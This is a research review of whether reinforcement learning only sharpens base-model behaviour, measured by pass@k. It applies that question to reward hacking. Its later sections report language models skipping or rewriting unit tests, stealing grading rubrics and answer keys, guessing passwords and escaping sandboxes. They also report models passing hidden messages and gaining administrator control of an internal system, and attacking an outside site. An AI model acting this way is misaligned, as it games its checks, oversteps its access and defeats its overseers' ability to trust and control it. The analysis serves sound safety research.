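Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 10% of attempts. After training, the model solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%, but its pass@k can never exceed 50%. The base model's pass@k overtakes it at seven attempts and reaches 99.9% at 64, so the two curves cross on a graph. Researchers read this crossing as a sign of sharpening, because the trained model is more reliable on some problems the base model could already solve but solves no new ones.

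A crossing doesn't prove this, since a model could learn to solve ten new problems and stop solving twenty old ones. Detecting that requires comparing the models problem by problem.

### The results of Yue and colleagues

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known comparison. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions of each trained with GRPO. They also tested models on programming and questions about images. In all three areas, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts increased, typically in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

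In a more controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH and held back 821 others. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
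| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy on the held-out problems more than doubled and pass@256 fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised held-out accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Some of the narrowing therefore seems to come from training too long on a small set of problems.

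The number of rollouts also helps explain the result. Each step used 128 problems with 8 responses each, so the run produced about 460,000 responses, or 230 per training problem. If the base model solved a problem less than once in a thousand attempts, the run probably never produced a correct answer to it. The pass@256 score could therefore rise substantially only if skills learned on easier problems carried over to these harder ones, and evidently few did.

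Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME24, the 2024 edition of the contest, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one stretch of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. These numbers are small, and running the same model twice would also change the result on a few problems that it can only sometimes solve, so the crossings across many benchmarks are better evidence than either list.

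The choice of algorithm made little difference. Models trained with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the held-back problems within 256 attempts, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128 a little. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 a lot, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to preserve the base model's behaviour.

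Trained models also give less varied answers, so the team raised the sampling temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's. This recovered only part of the lost coverage.

### Lucky guesses

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would get it right at least once about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects to pass@k for this reason, since it approaches 1 as k grows for any problem the model has some chance of getting right. The paper describes two models that are each right half the time, but pass@k rises with more attempts for only one of them. This would happen with a model that flips a coin on every yes-or-no question, whereas pass@k would stay flat for a model that always gets the same half right. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*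 (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 for the same reason.

Lucky guesses affect programming results much less, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests, and the curves crossed there too. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems, those with accuracy below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems. On AIME24, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had at least one sound solution for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model had one for 4 of 6.

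However, it is hard to judge whether reasoning is sound. In one solution that the paper presents as correct, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 437 and twice 234, but takes their total to be 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model still reaches the right answer, 73. It used the correct equation, so it did more than guess, but it also needed luck.

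Correct guesses should count when pass@k is used to estimate what training can find, because a right answer reached by bad reasoning earns the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning. A high pass@k that comes partly from guessing overstates how well the base model can reason, but it correctly measures how often training would have something to reinforce.

### The perplexity test

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the trained model's *reasoning*, and not just its answers, was already present in the base model. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

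perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens) )

where T is the number of tokens. They took two AIME24 problems and generated 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical responses. The team concluded that the trained model's solutions already existed in the base model's distribution.

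The test used only two problems, and perplexity is a poor detector of rare decisions because it averages over the whole text. If the base model would choose one crucial token in a 1,000-token response only once in a million times, that token would raise the perplexity by about 1.4%. The response would look ordinary in this test even though the base model would almost never write it.

Training seems to act mostly on a few tokens. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compared the probabilities that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave to 2,048 tokens of mathematical text before and after training. The 5% of tokens where the base model was least certain accounted for half of the total change. Part of this is automatic, since a probability that is already near 1 can barely increase. Still, the result fits the idea that training mostly settles choices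 where the base model was uncertain, such as which method to try.

### Distillation as a contrast

Distillation trains a model to imitate text written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and the distilled version solved more problems at every number of attempts. This is because the stronger model supplies the text, so imitation can raise the probability of a solution the weaker model would never have sampled.

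Wu and colleagues compared imitation and reinforcement learning more fairly by training both from the same base model on the same dataset. With 256 attempts per problem, imitation solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six mathematics benchmarks, while reinforcement learning solved fewer on four and more on two. On Minerva, reinforcement learning solved more problems than imitation with one attempt (41% to 36%) but fewer with 256 (55% to 67%).

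The same reasoning applies to cheating. If the imitation data contain examples of an exploit, the model can start reinforcement learning much more likely to use it.

### The comparison with Atari and Go

Yue and colleagues explain the ceiling they found by comparing language models with earlier game-playing agents. DQN, which played Atari games, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from random play, kept improving with no obvious limit set by their starting point. In a conference talk on the paper, they used AlphaGo's famous 37th move in one game as the standard for a strategy that an agent discovers for itself. They said that RLVR, as open research groups practise it, may not yet have produced a comparable discovery.

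They point to two differences. The first is the number of things the agent could do, which the talk puts at roughly 10^768 for Go and 10^10,000 for text. The second is pretraining, which makes it possible to earn reward but also keeps exploration close to what the base model already does. Most responses unlike the base model's usual output are nonsense and earn no reward, so training makes them less likely and reinforces successful responses within the model's usual range.

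The size of the action space explains less than it seems to, since DQN failed on Montezuma's Revenge with only 18 actions to choose from. In Go, an agent that plays against itself never has a tiny chance of earning reward, because every finished game has a winner and its opponent is equally strong. AlphaGo Zero also chose its training moves with a tree search, a form of directed exploration that standard language-model training lacks.

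The point about pretraining is stronger, but it applies better to random tokens than to changes of plan, because a model that changes its plan still produces fluent text. The talk lists sampling one token at a time among the reasons exploration stays narrow, and suggests agents that interact with tools as one way past the limit.

### Larger samples and longer training

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a version of GRPO designed for long runs. Among other changes, it periodically resets the drift penalty's reference model so the policy can keep changing. Its developers reported in 2025 that such training lets a model solve problems its base model can't. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested this claim with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 16,384 per logic puzzle.

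Of 3,404 questions, 2,388 were solved by both the 1.5-billion-parameter base model and the later ProRL model, and 793 by neither. The ProRL model solved 48 that the base model had missed and missed 175 that the base model had solved. Its coverage therefore shrank overall, but the base model had solved three quarters of the questions, so there were more to lose than to gain. The ProRL model lost 6.8% of the questions the base model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had missed. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics.

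On some puzzles, the gap between the trained and base models depends heavily on k, the number of attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy from 12% to 96%, yet with 2,048 attempts both models solved every question. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other puzzles, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model even at the largest number of attempts. Those three results are the best evidence that long training sometimes lets a model find solutions that the base model can't find in practice.

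Training also made some unlikely solutions less likely. For AIME 2024 questions that neither the base model nor the trained model solved, Wu and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on reasoning written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity was 8.8 under the base model and 14.9 under the trained model. This increase is expected from the calculation by Plyusov and colleagues, in which reinforcing common successes lowers the probability of rare ones that were not sampled in the batch.

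Verma repeated the comparison on a more recent base model, Qwen3-14B, after 200 steps of training. Training raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed to solve. A difference of one problem in 30 means nothing by itself, as Verma largely acknowledges, though a planned longer run was cancelled because of the result. The lack of any gain on those ten problems is slightly more informative.

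The choice of training problems may matter more than the length of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that a model trained with ordinary RLVR scored slightly below the base model on average when each had 256 attempts per problem, with gains on some benchmarks and losses on others. A model trained with a curriculum aimed at problems near the limit of its ability solved some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts.

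### Changing what training rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate, so raising one problem from 50% to 60% counts as much as raising another from 0 to 10%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method, MaxRL, that aims at the average *logarithm* of the success rate instead. On that scale, going from 0.1% to 1% is worth as much as going from 10% to 100%. The link with pass@k comes from expanding the logarithm:

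log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

In the series expansion of log p, each (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Maximising log p therefore improves pass@k for every k, with less weight on larger k, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only pass@1.

The change is one line of code. MaxRL computes the advantage of a response as (r − mean) / mean, while GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead. If half of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1 under both methods. If only one is correct, it gets 3.9 under GRPO and 15 under MaxRL.

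The paper trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. GRPO lost coverage at large k, as in the earlier studies. MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons, and its single-attempt accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's. So at least part of the narrowing comes from an objective that gives too little weight to rare successes, rather than from an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

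Like GRPO, MaxRL learns nothing from a group in which every response fails, so it doesn't make the first success easier to find. It would presumably also reinforce a rare exploit more strongly than GRPO does, since a lone exploit in a group of 16 would get an advantage of 15 too.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, asked whether a model could get the same gains just by becoming more confident. They trained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with a reward equal to the base model's own log-probability for the response, so nothing checked whether the answer was right. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way peaked at 63.5% on a standard mathematics test, then fell to 19.6% because the most probable responses tend to be short and the model drifted towards them. With a reward for correct answers, it finished at 66.9%. The advantage of rewarding correct answers was clearer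 on harder contest problems.

Mittal and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Yue and colleagues, because "sharpening" has a different meaning in each. Mittal and colleagues use it for making the base model's most likely responses even more likely. In the pass@k studies, it means making rewarded responses more likely, among those the base model already produces. Mittal and colleagues' results are also all for a single attempt, so they don't show whether the reward led the model to solve problems the base model couldn't solve even with many attempts. They do suggest that an exploit can become more common without being the base model's most likely response, as long as the grader rewards it.

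### Agents that act over many turns

Most of this evidence comes from single answers to mathematics and programming questions. An agent that searches documents or runs commands can fail in more ways, and reinforcement learning may add more there.

*KARL* (2026), from the research group at the software company Databricks, trained the open-weight model GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. One task, writing reports from biomedical papers, is scored by how many of the expected facts appear, so the paper uses *max@k*, the best score among k attempts. After three rounds of training, the trained model's best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best score in 16.

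A second experiment sorted search questions by how often the starting model got them right in 16 attempts. After training on the questions it sometimes got right, the model gave at least one correct answer to 37.2% of the questions it had always got wrong. It could still solve all the questions it had always got right.

The paper takes this as evidence that training went beyond sharpening, but 16 attempts are too few to show that. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, it will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. The starting model may therefore have been able to solve many of the "unsolved" questions occasionally. In the studies that found a crossing, it often came well after the 16th attempt. A second set of 16 attempts from the starting model would have shown how many questions change category by chance.

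Zhu, Jin and colleagues (*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on multi-turn programming, database queries, tool use and a small grid game. The models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew, but their lead depended on how many turns the agent could take. On the programming task, with eight attempts and the full ten turns, a trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 59% of problems and the base model solved 48%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved 29% and the base model 34%.

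From the same position, the trained model chose the better next action slightly less than half the time. Right after an error that the researchers had inserted, it chose the better action about two thirds of the time. By a rough calculation, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error in 12% of attempts. If it learns to recover from half its errors, it completes the task in 36%.

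Zhu and colleagues also found that the trained agent's individual actions were only slightly less probable under the base model than the base model's own actions, but whole successful episodes were far more probable under the trained model. They suggest this could explain how training extends what an agent can do without producing any unusual single action. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because sharpening alone would also produce many small increases in confidence that add up over a long text.

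In contrast, the Meta study *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that base models given a simple prompt and a forgiving parser for tool calls overtook their post-trained versions in most cases as the number of attempts grew. The study compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three agent benchmarks, using up to 128 attempts. On one benchmark, the prompt and parser raised the base models' average success within 32 attempts from 15% to 49%.

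The clearest example is Gemma 4 31B on a simulated shopping site, where the base model solved 88% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts and the finished model 56%. The tasks had moved to the extremes:

| Result in 128 attempts | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0% | 26% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44% |

The finished versions had gone through the developers' whole post-training process, including imitation of written examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. The researchers also switched off the finished models' extended reasoning. But they reported a similar loss after training models with reinforcement learning alone on a single kind of task.

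The results for agents therefore depend heavily on the number of attempts and on whether the base model gets help formatting its actions. An apparently new ability may be one the base model already had but couldn't express in the required format.

Nearly all of these models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so evidence on larger models is also limited. In the talk, Yue and colleagues described a preliminary test with the same outcome on Magistral Medium, a reasoning model close to the frontier in mid-2025. Developers of the leading closed models don't release their base models, so outsiders can't compare them with the trained versions. Those developers also train for longer and on far more varied tasks, which could produce more carry-over from easy problems to hard ones than 450 steps on 2,000 problems did.

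### What sharpening would mean for exploits

These studies measure correct answers, not exploits. But the update treats all rewarded responses the same way, so if training mainly sharpens, it should also amplify exploits that the base model already samples. The share of correct answers on graph colouring rose from 12% to 96%, and an exploit that starts at 12% could become as frequent.

The drift towards "always" and "never" suggests that exploits may disappear on tasks with plenty of honest solutions and become dominant on tasks the model can't do honestly. Oh and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning also amplifies *incorrect* actions that the base model already prefers, so preference alone can make some bad behaviour more common.

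If a model never succeeds at a task in a pass@k study, that is also weak evidence about the success rates that matter in training. The table gives the highest success probability that is compatible, at the 95% level, with seeing no successes.

| Attempts, all failed | Study that used this many | True probability could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | *KARL* | 17% |
| 64 | Verma | 4.6% |
| 128 | Oh and colleagues | 2.3% |
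| 256 | Yue and colleagues, on Omni-MATH | 1.2% |
| 8,192 | Wu and colleagues, on mathematics | 0.04% |

Pass@k also measures coverage one problem at a time. Training can find an exploit that works on every task while practicing on any one of them, and pass@k doesn't count those extra chances.

A developer could apply the same method to exploits by sampling the base model on the training tasks and counting how often it cheats. Even a few cases would be a strong warning. Finding none in 10,000 samples would rule out only rates above about 0.03%. At that rate, a training run of a million rollouts would still contain about 300 examples to reinforce.

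## Reward hacking reported by developers and evaluators

Since late 2024, AI companies and outside evaluators have caught many language models reward hacking. What we can learn about exploration from these cases depends on whether a model found the exploit during training, how often the starting model already used it, and whether the exploit was a short, familiar trick or a long, new plan.

### OpenAI's coding tasks

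*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model of the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. For each task, the model received a partly written program and had to make all the program's unit tests pass. It alternated between reasoning in text and taking actions such as viewing or editing files.

During training, the model discovered two exploits that affected nearly all training environments. Each time, the rate of cheating rose sharply and fell only after staff noticed the exploit and fixed the bugs that allowed it. This case alone refutes the claim that limits on exploration always prevent reward hacking. It is also consistent with the earlier arithmetic for exploits that work on every prompt.

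One exploit that OpenAI published takes three lines of code. The model planned to add a function to a settings file that the testing program reads before it runs, so that the program would skip every test. Testing programs commonly let users skip tests, so the base model had probably seen a lot of code that does this. But OpenAI doesn't report how often the model tried the exploit before reinforcement learning, so the initial rate could have been one in a hundred attempts or one in a million.

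The model often stated its intent in its reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints longer excerpts from the same research. In one, the model turns to cheating after noting that its honest attempt still runs out of time. It works out that the tests only call the main function and check its return value, and decides, in a few ordinary words, to return success immediately when the input is empty.

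The excerpts show that a model knew it was not doing the task as intended, but not that it generally preferred reward to the task, which Turner predicted would not happen. A later experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, comes closer to showing such a preference. According to Rogero, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 on assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading algorithm preferred, then tested what it did when these conflicted. o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. This is some evidence against Turner's prediction, though from one model.

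### What METR saw in finished models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were gaming its tests. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, the main finding was that some models, especially o3, often exploited the test environment on a set of research engineering tasks. The easiest task to cheat on was speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model.

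METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Rogero reprints the results:

| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 attempts per wording, so the differences between wordings may be due to chance. Cheating was clearly common in these runs, but METR tested finished models, so its rates don't show whether training had rewarded the same tricks.

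By 2026, some exploits took many more steps. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched the internet for the answer key and tried to decode it. Anthropic documented 18 such attempts, two of which succeeded.

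Exploration within one episode can give a long plan like this a fair chance of success, even if training never rewarded it.

An exploit can also be new to a developer but already described in the model's training text. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests, describes two exploits by Claude Mythos Preview that no earlier model had shown. In one, the model had to speed up training code and moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed section. In the other, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Training on the test data is among the best-known mistakes in machine learning, so a base model's training text certainly includes descriptions of it.

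### Reports from inside training runs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives much more detail about training. In part of that training, the model operated simulated computers through the screen. A small fraction of the tasks opened on a login page but did not supply a password, which rewarded the model for guessing common passwords such as "admin123" and, in more extreme cases, for creating new access keys to get past the page. Anthropic noticed the problem fairly early in the run, when staff read some of the episodes.

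Anthropic then tested its models on computers that had not shown this problem in training. Every Claude model tested, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess a password in 100% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more drastic in about 20%. Anthropic concludes that the behaviour had generalised from training. This is plausible, but the test can't establish it because every model behaved the same way. A copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning would have been a better comparison.

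A wider audit found that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it easy. For instance, models had searched for files containing the answers or tampered with the software running the task. Anthropic removed these environments from future runs.

Anthropic also measured cheating on programming tasks by sampling episodes at every step of training. An automated classifier detected attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task, and checked whether they earned reward. For Mythos 5.1, rewarded cheating occurred in about 0.06% of episodes on a large family of these tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. However, the classifier flagged attempts in about 20% of Mythos 5.1's episodes on the environments that model shared with other recent models. Mythos 5.1 apparently looked for leaked answers often but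 seldom found any that earned reward, so the environments limited its rewarded cheating more than a lack of exploration did.

It is harder to explain why the rate of rewarded cheating stayed roughly stable throughout training. At 0.06%, a million episodes would contain about 600 rewarded cheats, and reinforcing them would be expected to make cheating more common. One possible reason it didn't is that most of these exploits worked in only one environment, so a success in one did little to strengthen cheating in the others. Honest solutions may also have earned the same reward, which would give exploits no advantage. The stable average could also hide individual exploits that became more common and then faded. In any case, a model can be rewarded for an exploit without its overall rate of cheating rising the way it did in OpenAI's run.

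When developers close one loophole, a model may try another. The Qwen team, whose open-weight models were used in many of the experiments described earlier, blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub. Rogero reports that the team's agents then tried to get around the block with other commands.

The most elaborate case occurred at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently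 to cheat on their tests.

This incident is the best evidence that models can find long, novel exploits in practice. It also violates the earlier calculations' assumption that rollouts are independent. If one agent can leave a message about a weakness it has found, the next agent can start from there, much as *Go-Explore* started from states saved in its archive. Estimates based on independent samples could therefore greatly understate what communicating agents will find.

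### How common the exploits were before training

The answers to the three questions are uneven:

| Case | When the exploit appeared | Rate in the starting model | Kind of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding tasks, 2025 | During training | Not given | The printed example is short and familiar |
| METR's tests, 2025 and 2026 | In finished models | Not given | Some took many steps |
| Mythos 5.1 guessing passwords | During training | Not given | Short and familiar |
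| Mythos 5.1 taking outside answers | During training | Not given, but roughly stable from the first steps | Not broken down |
| OpenAI's incident, 2026 | During training and testing | Not given | Long and novel |

None of these reports shows that reinforcement learning found an exploit the base model could not have produced. Showing this would require sampling the base model a very large number of times on the same tasks.

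*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Each pair was a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The models were tested in eight settings where they could score well by doing something the designers did not intend. In one setting, a programming problem came with a test that expected a wrong answer, and a model cheated if it wrote code to pass that test too.

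In all four pairs, the trained model cheated more often than the starting model, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Cheating rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings, to about four times the original rate, and by 43% in the others. A percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, so each starting model must already have cheated sometimes. Training made these existing exploits more common, as it did with correct answers in the pass@k studies.

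However, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately included exploits that take little skill, so their results are weak evidence about elaborate ones. Part of the increase may also come from the models becoming more competent, since the starting models sometimes didn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to be able to cheat.

Anthropic measured how often a model reasons about a grader that the prompt never mentions. Mythos 5.1 did this in most of its long programming episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate hardly rose afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that similar reasoning about grading and monitoring increased slightly during training, though this varied between datasets. According to Anthropic, most of this reasoning doesn't lead to cheating. But thinking about the grader is often the first step towards exploiting it, and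 Mythos 5.1 did not have to discover that step through reinforcement learning.

Before reinforcement learning begins, a model may also have learned from earlier models. Anthropic's training data include text generated by other models, and any of that text could reflect habits that earlier training had rewarded. Rogero describes a harmless example from OpenAI. A reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of those answers, and those models also became fixated on goblins. In the same way, an exploit that is rare in one model could become common through training and then be part of the next model's starting behaviour.

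### Exploits that training may have missed

Reports of reward hacking include only the exploits that someone noticed. Anthropic had tested its computer-use environments before training, but partly with older models that could not find some of the exploits. It has since learned that weaker models find more of these exploits when given much more computation and suitable prompts. This resembles the pass@k results. An environment that passes such a test may therefore still contain exploits that a stronger model would find.

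Some exploits are rare even in a finished model. One of Anthropic's partners ran thousands of trials in which Fable 5.1 worked inside a sandbox but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one trial, the model sent code that read files outside the sandbox during compilation. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. A small test could easily have missed this behaviour, although a long training run would probably have sampled it many times.

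A low rate of cheating in a finished model doesn't mean that the model found no exploits during training. OpenAI penalises cheating when it arises in training, and it tested the effect with some very hard hacking problems. It planted a second copy of each answer on a separate server that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that server in 55.4% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after the Hugging Face incident, when Sol already existed, so Sol had almost certainly never earned reward for this particular exploit, and its general skill and persistence were enough to mount the attack.

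A penalty also depends on exploration, because training can penalise only the cheating that the model samples and the grader detects. Astra's clean result did not hold in every situation. The UK AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge in 60 of 499 attempts. These included inventing false identities to get harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge in 2 of 500 attempts.

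Rates have also fallen sharply between recent Claude models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

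Part of such a fall may come from models recognising that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A model that cheats less when it expects a test still knows how to cheat. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

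To count the exploits that training misses, researchers need tasks whose loopholes they know in advance.

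## Training experiments with known loopholes

Several groups have trained small open-weight models on tasks with a loophole that the researchers planted or deliberately left open. The model is rewarded by a grader it can fool, and a separate check, not used in training, tests whether it did the task. By comparing the two, the researchers can measure how often the model cheats at every step, including before training begins. Developers' reports mostly leave out that starting rate.

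Most of these experiments use programming problems and GRPO. The results depend heavily on where the exploit came from. Some models tried to cheat constantly from the first step, others did so in about one in a thousand attempts, and some needed a hint or earlier examples before they found the exploit during training.

### Exploits that the model tries from the start

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, write access to the function that tests their programs. They didn't prompt the models to use this access. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

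From the first step, the models rewrote the tests in a large share of rollouts, but they usually gained nothing because the new tests actually checked the program, and the program failed. After about ten steps, the models shifted to trying to solve the problems honestly, but they rarely succeeded. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with a test function that only printed a message, so no program could fail it. This kind of cheating dominated the rest of training. The same three phases appeared with five random seeds for each model.

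Like these models, agents playing Pitfall stopped taking actions that had cost them points, but the agents never found the reward that lay beyond those actions. The models did find a reward, presumably because a few rollouts still happened to contain a rewrite that worked. Wu and Tang suggest that the models also learned what passing output looks like from their honest attempts in between, which is plausible but harder to test.

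Wu and Tang tested whether a shortage of honest reward brought the cheating back. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, returned to cheating. They then limited how many correct rollouts could count towards each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner cheating returned. These results fit the earlier point that an exploit adds the most reward on tasks the model can't otherwise do.

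An exploit is sometimes easier to find than the intended behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection of small grid puzzles, into text and trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. In the Boat Race puzzle, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score measures progress around the track. The models immediately found that they could earn points by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. With the two larger models, the visible reward climbed to about 22 while the hidden score ended near zero. Completing laps would have brought the hidden score to about 50.

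Çağatan and Zhao describe this as a different kind of exploration failure from the one in ordinary reinforcement learning. The model interprets the grid well enough to head for the nearest reward, and then never samples a full lap. They tried several remedies on these puzzles. Prompting the model to consider unexplored areas only delayed the outcome. A small bonus for varied token choices didn't change the outcome in the puzzles where training had failed, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent. Assigning credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes didn't help either.

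Their explanation is incomplete for Boat Race, though. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the puzzle and got a visible reward of 24. Stepping back and forth can earn 22, so even if training had sampled a full lap, the visible reward would have favored it only slightly.

Island Navigation is a clearer exploration failure, because the visible reward matches the intended objective. The agent loses a point for every step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or the water. Models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, since drowning early loses fewer points than wandering. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal in one of its three runs. The Pitfall agents settled for a poor score in much the same way as the smaller models.

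### Rare exploits that training finds unaided

A benchmark from December 2025 gives the starting rate of a much rarer exploit. The prompt told Qwen3-4B that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its program, but not that the grader would use the model's own run_tests() if it wrote one. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat this way in 0.09% of attempts. In every run without countermeasures, exploits outnumbered correct solutions within 80 to 100 steps. After this training, the model cheated in 79% of attempts on the evaluation problems, even though the test function there had a different name. Copies trained without the loophole almost never cheated.

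Each step used 256 rollouts, so at the starting rate the exploit would appear once every four or five steps. The exploit overtook honest solutions after 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts, or roughly 20/α, where α is the exploit's starting probability. The earlier rough calculation implies that each success raised the exploit's probability by about 5%. With the same gain per success, an exploit a hundred times rarer would need about 2 million rollouts, but these runs had only about 50,000.

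The benchmark's designers also tried discarding every rollout that cheated successfully, so that no update could reinforce one. After training, the model still cheated in 0.9% of attempts. In some rollouts, the model solved the problem and also wrote its own tests. These rollouts counted as correct, so training made writing tests more common. A behaviour can therefore become more common without being rewarded itself, if training rewards a closely related behaviour.

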